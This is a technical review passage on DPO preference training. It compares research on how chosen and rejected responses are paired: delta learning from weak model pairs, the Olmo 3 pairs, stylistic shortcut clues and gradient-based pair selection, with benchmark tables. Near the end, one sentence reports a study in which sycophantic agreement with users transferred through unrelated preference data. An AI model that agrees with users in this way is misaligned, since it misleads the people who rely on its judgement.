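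If the benefit of preference training comes mostly from the chosen response, imitating that response might be enough. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the best responses alone and compared this with a version of DPO in which the current policy wrote the rejected responses. Their theory predicted that the two methods would perform similarly. Fine-tuning had a win rate of 35.8% on UltraFeedback, compared with 37.6% for DPO, and 18.7% on Open Assistant 2, compared with 19.0%. On the other benchmarks, the two methods differed by no more than a point.

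But in the UltraFeedback experiments, ordinary DPO, with the worst response as the rejected one, beat fine-tuning by about 3 points on MMLU and IFEval and 5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The model therefore learned something from the rejected responses that barely affected its AlpacaEval score.

The near tie on AlpacaEval also differs from the results with the model's own samples, where RAFT scored about 15 points lower than DPO. The responses in Pan and colleagues' pairs came from other models, many of them probably much better than the model being trained, so the model had more to gain from imitating them.

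They also tried replacing some of the off-policy data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model itself. With high-quality chosen responses, replacing 10% of the data raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. With poor chosen responses, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Replacing 20% gave no further gain in either case, and the TruthfulQA score fell by about 2 points with high-quality chosen responses. So the model's own responses can be useful as rejected responses, but they don't make up for poor chosen ones.

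### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two responses, even if it could already write something better than either. In their simplest demonstration, they counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per response.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
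|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning made the model imitate the examples, so it wrote fewer headings. DPO taught it that more headings were better, and it went far beyond anything in the data. (It ended up turning almost every word into a heading, which also shows how badly such extrapolation can go.)

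They then applied the idea to general training. Starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model that Pan and colleagues used, they took every chosen response from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, without using a judge to compare them. The figures are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score of the trained model |
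|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

Training on pairs from the two small Qwen models worked as well as training on the original Tülu 3 data, which relied on models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o. Treating the larger model's response as the better one was a good substitute for GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o chose the same response in 80.5% of pairs, and training on its labels instead gave almost the same average score (62.9).

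A proof for logistic regression, a much simpler model, gives some idea of why this works. Training pulls the student towards a better teacher and pushes it away from a worse one. Even if both teachers are poor, the difference between them points partly in the right direction. The teachers' errors add noise, but when the model has many dimensions, that noise is mostly unrelated to the student's errors. Training for too long still does harm, because the student starts to fit the noise.

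A difference in quality doesn't always help, though. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance improved as the average rating gap grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Two pairings made the model worse than it was before DPO. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, while the rejected ones came from the 32-billion-parameter model in one pairing and the 14-billion-parameter model in the other. The likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid responses that were much better than its own.

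### Where the two accounts agree

Geng and colleagues draw a different lesson from Pan and colleagues, but much of the two papers' evidence agrees. Both found that widening an already clear gap between the chosen and rejected responses adds little, and that training on pairs of weak responses can still improve a model. On UltraFeedback, DPO on the two worst responses to each prompt raised Pan and colleagues' model from 12.7% to 25.8% on AlpacaEval. Geng and colleagues accept that the chosen response must not be too poor, since pairs from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a smaller improvement than the size of their gap would predict.

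When chosen responses were already better than the model's own, Geng and colleagues found that improving them further hardly helped, while Pan and colleagues found that the benefit continued up to the best response available. The choice of benchmark explains some of this disagreement. Going from the worst to the best chosen responses on UltraFeedback raised AlpacaEval scores by 10.7 points but GSM8K and IFEval scores by only about one, so an average over 11 benchmarks would hide much of the effect.

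It can't be the whole explanation, because Geng and colleagues' small-model pairs also beat the Tülu 3 data on AlpacaEval itself, by 36.1% to 32.8%. Pan and colleagues' measure of quality may have contributed. They sorted responses with a reward model, and if it gave high scores to the same kinds of responses as the AlpacaEval judge, choosing its top-scoring responses would have helped on that benchmark in particular.

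### A strong model paired with a weak one

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses delta learning on a large scale. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. For the reasoning models, both Qwen models wrote out their thinking before answering. Further fine-tuning on the larger model's reasoning made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO on the pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.1 to 72.7. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.1, compared with 71.9 without DPO. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run.

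The developers also compared ways of building the pairs for the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning, averaging the results over nine benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Pairs from the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer models and a newer GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
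| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair together | 60.4 |

Better models and a better judge brought no improvement at first, probably because nearly all the responses were good, so the pairs had little contrast. Choosing worse rejected responses added 2 points. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that the rejected response matters less, because their lowest-ranked responses were already much worse than the best.

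Combining the two kinds of pair gave the highest average score, but more than two thirds of the gain over the Qwen3 pairs alone came from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The other eight benchmarks improved by about one point on average.

The Olmo 3 results support the idea that contrast matters. They provide less evidence about whether weak responses are enough, since Qwen3 32B was a strong model by the standards of the time. The chosen responses also tended to be longer than the rejected ones, by at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the pairs. For chat prompts, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. The resulting model did worse on some benchmarks after DPO but better after reinforcement learning.

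### Learning to recognise the author

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes them also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how strong this clue can be. If the two models use a stylistic feature at rates p_c and p_r, someone who looked only at that feature could pick the chosen response with accuracy

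$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone are enough to identify the chosen response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. In one dataset, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the chosen and rejected answers to maths problems from formatting alone, without using length.

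To measure the damage, Curci and colleagues rebuilt OLMo 2's preference data using the same prompts but a single pair of models. The original data, with responses from many models and labels from an AI judge, raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score by 4.8 points. The single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 on average. During training, the models learned to rank the single-pair data much more accurately than the original data, which suggests that they were learning the style clues. Tang and colleagues had already found that a model can rank responses accurately without writing good ones.

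This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results. In one of their tests, on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the small Qwen pairs matched the original OLMo 2 data (55.0 against 54.8). But Curci and colleagues used different pairs of models and mostly trained smaller or older models, so neither result rules out the other. Some pairs of models may differ mainly in quality and others mainly in style.

If style clues are the problem, drawing responses from a larger group of models should help, because no single habit would always mark the preferred response. Curci and colleagues tried this with nine models, using benchmark scores to decide which model's response to prefer. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.0 for Gemma2-2B, but Mistral-7B didn't improve. All the gains were still well below those from the judged data. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because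 they didn't remove the style differences from a fixed pair and retrain.

Fixed pairs may also teach a model unintended habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with the user can transfer to a model through pairs unrelated to agreement. Its tests include Olmo 3's combination of Qwen3 32B and 0.6B.

### Selecting the pair with the largest expected gain

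Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, derive a pairing rule from the DPO update itself. They ask how much one training step on a pair would raise the average quality of the policy's responses. If the updates for different responses are roughly equal in size and don't interfere with one another, the answer is proportional to

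$$\sigma(-z)\,\big(q(y_w) - q(y_l)\big)$$

Here q is the quality score, and z measures how much more the model favours the chosen response than the reference policy does. Before training, z is zero for every pair, so the rule picks the best and worst responses. Later, it can pick a pair with a narrower gap that the model hasn't learned yet. For example, a pair with a gap of 3.5 and a z of 2 scores 0.42, while one with a gap of 2 and a z of 0 scores 1.

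Jin and colleagues tested the rule on writing in the style of a particular user, with LLaMA2-7B and ten candidate responses per prompt. They scored quality by overlap with what the user had written. For news headlines, the overlap (ROUGE-1, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.224 after supervised fine-tuning. Choosing pairs by the model's own likelihood ratios lowered it to 0.196, choosing them by the widest quality gap raised it to 0.251, and the full rule raised it to 0.264.

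The selection score and the final test both used the same kind of overlap, which favours the method. On the other three tasks, the full rule improved on simply choosing the pair with the widest quality gap by less than 0.003, so nearly all the benefit came from pairing the best candidate with the worst.
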